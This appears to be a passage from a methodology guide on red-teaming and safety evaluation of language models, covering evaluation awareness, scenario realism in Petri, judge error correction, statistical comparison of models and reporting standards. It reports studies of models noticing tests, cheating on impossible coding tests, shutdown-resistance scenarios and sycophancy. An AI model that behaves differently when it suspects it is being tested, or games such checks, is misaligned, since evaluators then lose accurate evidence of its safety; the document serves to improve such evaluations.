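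Research on another model suggests a third possibility, that weakening awareness also weakens refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the neurons in the open-weight model QwQ-32B whose activity differs most when it mentions a test. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values almost eliminated such mentions. It also reduced refusals, even in conversations where the model had not mentioned a test. The change in mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that supports refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, and the model still rarely mentioned a test.

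Anthropic's control directions don't rule out the same overlap in Opus 4.6, because there is no particular reason to expect a direction about trains to affect refusal. The increase in cooperation with misuse is therefore a reason to suspect that the tests overstate the model's safety, but it doesn't show by how much.

The suppression was also incomplete. In a contrived blackmail scenario, Anthropic estimated the model's unstated awareness using a tool that translates activations into words. The estimate fell substantially but remained fairly high. Suppressing awareness had no significant effect on two tests of biology knowledge, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding what it knew.

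Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on open-weight models' benchmark behaviour, while another found that it raised refusals in Kimi K2.5. Evaluators therefore have no standard correction, and it is better to remove avoidable cues before the test.

### Removing cues in Petri 2.0

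Anthropic tested two ways of making scenarios more realistic for the January 2026 release of Petri 2.0. In the first, researchers rewrote the seeds to include specific and varied names and places, removed language implying that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and later in the conversation. The second was a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the tester model's actions and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. The target model receives only the version that passes.

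The experiment used ten target models and two tester models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every transcript independently. On Claude models, the median relative fall in stated awareness was 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. If a model had mentioned a test in 20% of conversations, a fall of 47.3% would leave about 10.5%. The combined fall is close to the roughly 51% expected if the two methods worked independently (1 − 0.783 × 0.628), so they seem to remove mostly different cues.

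Anthropic developed both methods by looking for stated awareness. It expected unstated awareness to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most target models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a likely explanation. The planted opportunities now appeared later and among mundane material, and some models missed them. The lower score therefore partly reflects what the models noticed, and is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved if they had noticed the opportunities.

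The same can happen in a dangerous-knowledge test if the persona buries its question about step B in a long, harmless message. Suppose the target model gives dangerous help in 6 of 100 conversations but overlooks the question in 30 others. The attack success rate is 6% over all conversations and 8.6% over the 70 in which the model addressed the question. Judges should therefore record whether the model responded to the dangerous part.

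### Giving the tester real material

Kissane and colleagues measured deployment realism with a realism win rate. A judge model sees a test transcript next to a real one and picks the one it judges to be real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so 50% would mean that it can't tell the two apart. They preferred this to asking for a realism rating because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real transcripts as tests.

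They then gave Petri's tester model a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In 50 coding audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audits tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would cheat when asked to fix software without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The cheating rate did not change significantly. Either awareness of being tested had little effect on cheating, or the model changes its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, a possibility Kissane and colleagues raise.

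Real material helped much less when the task itself made the scenario unrealistic. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with the library. A more detailed and realistic seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it further to 19.3%.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two further methods. In critique refinement, the tester model drafts its next action, and a separate copy of the target model explains how to make it look more like real use. The tester revises the draft, and a copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiment, the tester developed four drafts in parallel, each through two rounds of criticism, and copies of the target then chose among the four.

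DISH, short for Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, runs the target model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. The system prompt and tool definitions are therefore real, but the tester still writes the user's messages and the tool results. Anthropic describes DISH as an add-on to Petri 3.0.

The table shows realism win rates for four target models. The critique refinement seeds covered many subjects, while the DISH seeds covered only coding.

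| Target model | General seeds, Petri alone | General seeds, critique refinement | Coding seeds, Petri alone | Coding seeds, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every rate is far below 50%, so the models could still usually pick out the test when asked. The improvements from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and DISH did not reduce stated awareness. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding tests.

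Critique refinement also changed what the tests measured. The conversations became longer, more gradual and less openly harmful. Sonnet 4.6 had refused in the original tests, where the user announced the harm, but it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5, which had been the most willing to follow blunt harmful requests, showed less concerning behaviour once those requests were gone.

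Sonnet 4.6's change cannot be attributed to lower awareness alone, because the new requests were also harder to recognize as harmful. The tests also drifted from their seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, whose criticism rarely considered the test's purpose. An evaluator who uses the method for dangerous-knowledge requests should check that the persona still asks for step B and has the same intent.

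### What carries over to knowledge requests

The library of real material and DISH were developed for agentic coding, where much of the model's input is software. A person who asks a chatbot about topic 1 sends only text. The evaluator can still use the product's real system prompt and tools, but these don't make the person's messages more natural.

Kissane and colleagues ran into this problem in five scenarios that tested whether the model flatters users. Giving the tester model many real messages as examples did not substantially improve the realism of the messages it wrote. This result is more relevant to chat-based tests of dangerous knowledge than the large improvement in coding is.

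Critique refinement is easier to transfer because it works on messages as well as tool results. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried it on 149 seeds, some of which involved misuse, but did not report a separate test on requests for weapons knowledge.

Evaluators can also start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next answer. Rates of test awareness were much closer to those in real use than the rates in traditional tests were. Public chat data gave weaker but still useful predictions of how often a model would misbehave, so outside evaluators can use the method too.

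A representative sample of conversations, however, contains very few dangerous attackers. If one conversation in a million came from someone seeking help with a weapon, the roughly 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed would include about one such conversation. The method also generates only the next answer, so it can't follow a persona who reacts to a refusal. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for rare, severe risks.

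One could combine the two approaches by taking the opening of a real, harmless conversation in the same field and letting the persona continue it. This would supply natural context, but the real user's knowledge and style have to fit the persona, because a sudden change in either would be a new cue that the scenario is artificial.

### Four checks before the main test

**Comparison with real transcripts.** The evaluator pairs each scenario with real conversations and asks the target model which one is the test. Some of the real conversations should cover sensitive subjects, because otherwise the model could identify the scenario by its harmful topic alone. The evaluator can also pair real sensitive conversations with real mundane ones to see how much the subject alone makes a conversation look like a test. Suppose the model judges the sensitive conversation to be the real one in 30% of these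 pairings. A scenario that it judges real in 28% of pairings with the same mundane conversations is then about as realistic as its subject allows.

The result depends on the comparison set, and Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 transcripts in each of theirs. A judge may also react to superficial format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scored how well open-weight models distinguish tests from ordinary use, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. One model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on prompts where the format no longer revealed the answer. A high win rate also can't show that a real attacker would have had the conversation.

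**Stated awareness.** A judge searches the target model's reasoning and answers for mentions of a test and records whether the suspected tester is an evaluator, a user probing the model's limits, or a user checking its abilities. The search should include the parts of the conversation that the tester model abandoned. Petri's tester often rewinds after the target mentions a test, so the final version can lack a mention that an earlier one contained. Souly and colleagues report separate rates of these mentions for the final version, for any version, and for the average over all versions.

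This check can't detect awareness that the model doesn't state. It also works unevenly across developers, because some show a model's full reasoning and others show only a summary or nothing. As with failures, finding no mentions in a small sample doesn't rule out rare ones.

**Expert review** is the main check on attacker realism. Someone who has investigated real misuse reads the transcripts and judges whether an attacker with this profile would want this information, ask for it in this order, and continue after a refusal. A subject expert checks whether lacking the information would really hold the attacker up. But investigators mostly know about attackers who were caught, and experts may overlook signs of a test that a model picks up, such as a phrase that appears in many published tests.

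One way to check a scenario's realism is to remove one cue that suggests a test and run the scenario again. The best cue to remove is one from the environment that reveals nothing about the user, such as a placeholder company name in the system prompt. If the model then refuses less often, suspicion of the user is unlikely to explain the change. The result would be much harder to interpret if the cue were a persona's implausible confession of a motive, because the confession is also evidence about the user.

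Suppose an evaluator runs 200 scenarios with and without the placeholder name. The target model gives dangerous help only without the name in 18 scenarios and only with it in 6, and the outcome is the same in the other 176. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The evaluator should also remove the name from the benign controls. If refusals fall there too, the placeholder may have made the model more cautious in general.

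Removing a cue that a scenario is a test is better than adding a sentence that says the situation is real. When Nayan and colleagues added such a sentence to 200 harmful requests and tested 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2%. Telling the models that a grader would assess their answers lowered it to 13.2%. Both sentences may simply have made the models more careful.

The evaluator should also count refusals and dangerous help separately. In another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, describing a task as hypothetical reduced one model's outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but its compliance barely changed (11.2% and 11.4%). Ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals.

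Re-running a scenario with a cue removed can test only the cues that the evaluator has noticed. It can also miss a cue that matters. If either of two cues is enough to reveal the test, removing just one changes nothing. An evaluator who finds no effect from removing each cue separately should therefore remove them together before concluding that they don't matter.

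## Comparing models on the same scenarios

An evaluator runs the same 200 scenarios on two models, and the attacker succeeds in 12% of them against model A and 20% against model B. The claim that A is safer goes beyond these results, because it also covers requests the evaluator never sent and attackers who took no part. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference with one from a medical trial. Finding that more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one doesn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

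They propose that a comparison is meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, such as three-year survival on both drugs. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity. In a red-teaming test, coherence depends on the threat model and the rule for counting attempts, and validity depends on how well the prompts and judge used in the test represent that threat model. A larger sample doesn't help with either condition, because it only reduces chance variation.

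### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat lacked coherence. The researchers who proposed the newer method reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the older one. But they generated 392 answers per request with the newer method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The number of attempts alone could therefore explain much of the gap.

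The same error can occur in a comparison of models when one costs more to run. An evaluator who gives the expensive model fewer attempts makes it look safer.

Even when every model gets the same number of attempts, the ranking can depend on how many attempts that is. In an invented example, models A and B both fail in 10% of single attempts on 100 goals. Model A always fails on ten of the goals and never on the other 90, while model B has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. After 50 attempts per goal, the attacker has achieved 10% of the goals against A and about 99.5% against B (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

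Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are. Under most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. But as the answers became more random, a larger share of requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Evaluators should therefore publish both the single-attempt success rate and the rate after several attempts.

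Comparisons between topics have a different coherence problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. A model may get beginner-level prompts on one topic and graduate-level prompts on another. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable if both sets of requests come from real users, but it then describes how often the model fails in ordinary use, not which topic it is inherently weaker on.

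### The model alone or the deployed product

Two attack success rates can also differ because they were measured on different kinds of system. The table gives invented rates for two models, each with and without a product's system prompt and filters.

| | Model alone | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 3% |
| Model B | 8% | 5% |

Model B resists attacks better on its own, but model A resists them better when both models have their filters. A company building its own product on one of the models needs the first column. Someone who wants to know what a member of the public can get from each product needs the second. Comparing A's 3% with B's 8% serves neither purpose, although an evaluator may be tempted to do it when one developer offers only a product and the other only a downloadable model. The model alone is the right condition for an attacker who runs their own copy of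 an open-weight model, because they can leave out the filters.

Model settings also affect the comparison. For its Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic used each model's default randomness settings but generally switched off extended reasoning for its own and OpenAI's models to provoke more varied behaviour. This is sensible when searching for problems, but it means the scores were measured on a different system from the one people use when they leave reasoning on.

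### Harmful prompts that break no rule

Measurement can fail because of the prompts themselves. Without any attack method, the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. But many of the prompts asked for nothing that a provider forbids, so these rates may not mean that the models were very unsafe. One prompt asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. In the political category, only one prompt in ten was a clear violation, and several asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden without giving enough detail for it to do so.

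Invalid prompts can reverse a ranking because they penalize a model for answering reasonable questions. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, 20 are harmless and 80 are harmful.

| | Answers to 20 harmless prompts | Answers to 80 harmful prompts | Reported success rate | Rate on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 4 | 24% | 5% |
| Model B | 10 | 8 | 18% | 10% |

Model B gives dangerous help twice as often, but it looks safer in the reported figures because it refused ten questions that it should have answered. The evaluator can prevent this misleading result by having experts check, before the test, that complying with each prompt would meet the success criteria. Prompts that the experts judge harmless can still serve as benign controls.

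### A judge that is equally accurate on both models

Even if all the prompts are valid, a judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. Two properties of the judge matter here. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

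measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. When half of the answers are real successes, the judge's accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Many pairs of rates therefore give an accuracy of 80%, because the TPR only has to exceed the FPR by 60 percentage points.

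| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | (76 + 84) / 2 = 80% | (90 + 70) / 2 = 80% |
| Measured success rate | 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 16 = 46% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60% |

The judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B, so B appears 14 points worse. Readers could not detect this problem from the judge's accuracy alone.

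Successes are usually much rarer than 50% in tests of dangerous knowledge, so false alarms affect the measured rate more. With a true rate of 2% and a TPR of 90%, the measured rate is 2.8% if the FPR is 1% and 6.7% if it is 5%. A writing style that confuses the judge could more than double a model's apparent failure rate. False alarms also add up over repeated attempts and over the answers in a long conversation. With an FPR of 1% and independent errors, a model that never gives dangerous help will appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 attempts at each.

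*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found both problems in practice, using 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. On one model, the attack method that generated the most answers per request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

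These accuracy figures are lower than a judge would achieve in an ordinary test, because the researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. The difference between the two models matters more for comparisons than the low accuracy itself. Using several judges helped less than one might expect, because for some requests nearly all of them were wrong in the same way. Averaging a panel's scores, as Anthropic does in Petri 2.0, can reduce random disagreement but not shared errors.

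### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows the two error rates, they can reverse the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (46 − 16) / 60 = 50% for model A and (60 − 30) / 60 = 50% for model B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians developed for medical screening tests. The evaluator estimates the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

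A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this correction for classifiers that flag too much, but warns that it does not help with judges that miss many successes. In the example, the correction would give 38% for model A and 45% for model B. It removes the false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed, so a false difference of seven points remains.

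The correction also adds uncertainty, because it uses error rates estimated from a limited number of human-labelled answers. In another invented test, the judge flags 40 of 500 conversations (8%). In the calibration set, it flags 90 of 100 harmful answers and 10 of 200 harmless ones, so the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%. The corrected rate is (8 − 5) / (90 − 5) ≈ 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 8% by Lee and colleagues' method. Roughly 60% of the variance comes from the 200 harmless answers in the calibration set, so labelling more answers would help more than running thousands more conversations.

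To compare models, people should label a separate sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. When real successes are rare, this requires many labels. If 3% of a model's answers are real successes, a random sample of 300 contains only about nine, which is too few to estimate the TPR well. The evaluator can oversample flagged answers, but then has to adjust the estimates for the oversampling.

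The same two rates are useful when a developer compares a model with a fixed limit instead of another model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the rate the judge would measure for a model exactly at that limit. With a limit of 5%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, that rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% ≈ 7.4%.

A judge model may decline to score some answers. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to rate 893 test transcripts on how the tester had behaved. Claude Opus 5 declined 126 of them, mostly about CBRN and cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Where one judge's score was missing, the researchers used the other's alone. This keeps the transcripts but applies a different standard to the most sensitive subjects. If a judge is more likely to decline when an answer contains dangerous detail, the missing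 scores also make the worse model look better. It is fairer to have a person or another judge score both models' conversations for every seed with a missing score.

### How the mix of scenarios can reverse a ranking

Even with valid prompts and a perfect judge, the ranking of models can still depend on how many scenarios of each kind the test contains. For example, model A might do better on easy scenarios and model B on hard ones.

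| | Fails easy scenarios | Fails hard scenarios | Overall, 80% easy | Overall, 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 9.6% | 21% |
| Model B | 10% | 25% | 13% | 17.5% |

If *e* is the share of easy scenarios, A's overall failure rate is 40 − 38*e* percent and B's is 25 − 15*e* percent. The two are equal when 15 = 23*e*, or at about 65% easy scenarios. The evaluator can report that A fails less often if more than about 65% of the relevant requests are easy, and that B fails less often if the share is lower. Readers can then decide which case fits their own threat model, which they could not do from a single overall ranking.

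The mix of seeds is also why Anthropic is cautious about Petri's absolute scores. Anthropic considers the number of seeds that could plausibly provoke a given behaviour largely arbitrary. If an evaluator doubles a test set by adding seeds that no model could fail, every model's score halves but the ranking stays the same. Adding hard scenarios to the example above, however, changes the ranking. Relative scores are therefore more reliable than absolute ones, but they still depend on the mix of scenarios.

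If one model is better in every tier, it also ranks better overall, whatever the tier weights, as long as both models get the same weights. The weights can end up different when conversations drift or scores go missing. Suppose model C fails 5% of easy and 30% of hard scenarios, and model D fails 8% and 35%. C is safer in both tiers. But if half of C's usable conversations are easy and 80% of D's are, their overall failure rates are 17.5% and 13.4%, and D looks safer. The evaluator should count each model's usable conversations in each tier before calculating any total.

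A test that covers several kinds of task is likely to show models changing rank from one kind to another. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on threat-framework cases, standard harmful requests and tasks with tools, and no model kept the same rank on all three. Claude, for instance, had the lowest failure rate on the tool tasks but a considerably higher rate on the standard requests. The researchers recommend reporting a profile for each model instead of an overall winner.

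### Fixed scripts and adaptive testers

A fixed script sends models A and B the same messages, but those messages may work better against one model than the other. If the evaluator tested drafts of the script on A, the final version is likely to exploit A's weaknesses and miss some of B's. An adaptive tester can look for each model's weaknesses separately, but if B gets more dangerous questions, part of the difference in results may come from the questions.

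Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because, for example, one developer may have trained on the test questions. They also argue that a valid comparison doesn't always require the same procedure. A test of toxic speech in Canada, for instance, needs different wording in English and French, even though the definition should be the same. By this reasoning, conversations tailored to each model can count as the same test if the goal, the success criteria and the limits on the attacker are the same. Even then, the tester may be better at attacking one model than the other.

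In the CART experiments, the target's measured failure rate depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi as the target and tried all 49 combinations of seven models as the tester and the same seven as the judge. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. With Gemini as the judge, it was 9.7% when Claude wrote the tests and 77% when GPT did. Replaying fixed prompts without a tester gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge.

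CART's 77% failure rate for Kimi counts faults such as invented facts and needless refusals as well as dangerous help, so it does not show that Kimi gave dangerous help in most conversations. CART also spends more attempts on weaknesses it has already found. Its failure rates therefore depend on what the search finds, and a model with one obvious weakness can have a higher rate than a model with several hidden ones. In the main comparison, Claude wrote the tests and Gemini judged them for all seven targets, which included Claude and Gemini. Those two models' results could have been affected if a model is better or worse at attacking or judging its own family.

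An evaluator can choose among three designs, which support different claims.

| Design | What stays the same | Claim it supports if A has the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every message from the user | A fails less often than B on these messages |
| One adaptive tester with equal budgets | Goals, tester, and limits on messages and attempts | This tester gets less from A than from B for the same effort |
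| Several adaptive testers with equal budgets | Goals and limits, with every tester attacking both models | A is harder to attack for these testers, if the result holds for each of them |

Fixed scripts are best for checking whether an update to a model has brought back an old failure. Equal budgets suit a comparison between different models, where a script could easily favour one side. Using several testers costs the most, but it is the only one of these designs that can show whether the ranking depends on the tester. In an invented example, three testers have these success rates:

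| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 10% | 18% |
| Tester 2 | 14% | 20% |
| Tester 3 | 22% | 15% |
| Average | 15.3% | 17.7% |

Model A does better on average, but an attacker who could choose among the three testers would succeed 22% of the time against A and 20% against B. The result is also very weak evidence about other testers. If these three were a random sample of possible testers, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would be about ±20 points, no matter how many conversations each tester had. The evaluator should therefore report each tester's result and conclude only that the ranking depends on the tester.

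*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examines this problem for comparative safety tests without labelled answers. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The largest errors that did not cancel came from the tester.

Small changes to a tester's instructions can also matter. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as testers in Petri, with Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. In some conversations, the tester could consult a real software project. With Grok as the tester, access to the project lowered the targets' average scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the tester, both targets rarely cheated, with or without this access.

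In the tests for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user), the same software project lowered DeepSeek's scores and raised Grok's when GPT-5.6 Sol was the tester. The evaluator could thus alter the gap between two models with a change that looks neutral. These results come from only 20 conversations per combination and concern coding agents, so they don't show how large the effect would be for dangerous-knowledge requests. They do support Slater and colleagues' advice to pilot a test carefully before measuring anything with it. For a comparison, the pilot should include more than one tester.

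The study also lost data unevenly across the conditions being compared. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the tester for harmful requests, its provider's safeguards flagged the calls as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them, but only in the conditions without the software project. Because this would have distorted the comparison, Slater and colleagues excluded this tester from that part of the analysis.

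### Deciding whether a difference could be chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from sample to sample, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent conversations, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

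Conversations that share a seed aren't independent, so this formula doesn't fit them. Miller recommends clustering the standard errors, which treats each group of related questions as the unit that varies. On one reading test with many questions per text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Petri 2.0 produces 1,086 scores per model, but they come from only 181 seeds, each with two testers and three judges. Seeds that are variants of one original should share a cluster.

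When two models face the same seeds, the evaluator can also subtract their results seed by seed. This paired analysis removes most of the variation caused by some seeds being harder than others for both models. The following invented test has 40 seeds and five conversations per seed with each model.

| Number of seeds | Model A's failures out of 5 | Model B's failures out of 5 | Difference in rates (*d*) |
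|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |

Model A fails in 63 of 200 conversations (31.5%) and model B in 47 (23.5%), so the average difference is 0.08, or 8 points. To find its standard error, the evaluator subtracts 0.08 from each seed's difference, squares the results and adds them up:

9 × 0.32² + 1 × 0.48² + 30 × 0.08² = 1.344.

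The standard error is √(1.344 / (40 × 39)) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points. Because the calculation uses one average difference per seed, it accounts for both the clustering and the pairing. The next table compares this method with two other analyses of the same data.

| Analysis | Difference with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| All conversations treated as independent, no pairing | 8 points (−0.7 to 16.7) |
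| Clustered by seed, no pairing | 8 points (−9.1 to 25.1) |
| Clustered by seed and paired | 8 points (2.2 to 13.8) |

Only the paired analysis shows a clear difference, because the two models mostly fail on the same seeds and their results have a correlation of 0.89. If the correlation were 0.5, the interval would be about ±12 points and include zero. With so few seeds, a simpler check is also worthwhile. The models' results differ on ten seeds, and A does worse on nine of them. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

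Running each seed more times averages out the randomness in the answers but doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. In an example by Miller where difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two runs per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumptions, 200 conversations on 200 different seeds give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 points for 40 seeds run five times each. For a fixed number of conversations, it is therefore better to add new seeds than to repeat old ones, unless new seeds are expensive to write or the evaluator needs to know how often repeated attempts succeed. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions.

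The smaller the test, the larger a difference between models must be for the test to detect it reliably. In another of Miller's examples, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Under the same assumptions, the smallest difference detectable with Petri's 181 seeds is about seven points. The exact figures depend on how often the models fail and how strongly their results are correlated, and evaluators can estimate both from a pilot.

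Comparing many models requires a further correction. Seven models form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about one significant difference on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of models and adds this correction. He applied it to six models that had answered the same 1,497 exam questions, and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher need both the pairing and the correction.

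*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The same work describes a useful check, comparing two samples from a single model as if they came from different models. In red-teaming, the evaluator can run the whole procedure twice on model A, with the same seeds, tester and judge. If A's two results differ by six points, an eight-point gap between A and B is weak evidence that either model is safer.

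## Reporting, protecting and revising a test set

Evaluators have to report whether the attackers in a test were novices or experts, how often they tried, and whether the product's filters were on, because readers can't interpret a result such as "attackers succeeded in 8% of conversations" without these details. But publishing the whole test would give the scenarios to real attackers, and to developers who could train their models on them.

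### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A reviewer checks a model report against 28 criteria and gives one point, half a point or nothing for each. The reviewer doesn't count details that appear only in another document.

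Several criteria require a report to describe the threat model, including the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would make the model useful to that attacker. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, which is more precise than most developers' descriptions. The report should also give the scores that would show the model lacks a dangerous ability, and state whether the team chose them before the test.

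McCaslin and colleagues don't consider STREAM sufficient for red-teaming, because a list of benchmark questions has no persona, tester model or turn limit. The next table adapts STREAM to a scenario test, using invented entries.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether a chat product needs a stronger filter; it does if a novice succeeds in more than 2% of conversations |
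| Attacker profile | One person with a science degree, under $1,000 and no laboratory |
| Scenarios per cell | 5 for each of 16 combinations of topic and step; 77 of 80 usable, with 3 lost from topic 4, step D |
| Tester | Model and version, instructions, share of scenarios it refused to play |
| Judge | Model and version, rubric, error rates against human labels |
| Limits | 8 persona messages, 5 conversations per scenario, no rewinding |
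| Target model | Version, test dates, system prompt, reasoning setting, filters on or off |
| Results | Success rates per conversation and per scenario, confidence intervals, refusals of benign controls |
| Example | One redacted scenario, with a note on how typical it is |

In the third row, only two usable scenarios remain for step D of topic 4, so the team can claim almost nothing about that step.

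A company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, therefore recommends assessing the safeguards of each major deployment separately. Evaluators can describe their test conditions briefly. SecureBio, for example, reported that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological content filter switched off. Readers can therefore tell that the results describe the model's abilities, and that a member of the public would probably get less help from it.

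### What model reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reviewers had helped write the standard, but they invited the companies to dispute the verdicts before finalizing them.

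The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

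The format of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting virology experiments, where the model picks one correct answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers could not have known that it might be too easy to show a difference between the two models.

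These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies probably did worse. They are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. The audit did not cover red-teaming.

### Openness and secrecy

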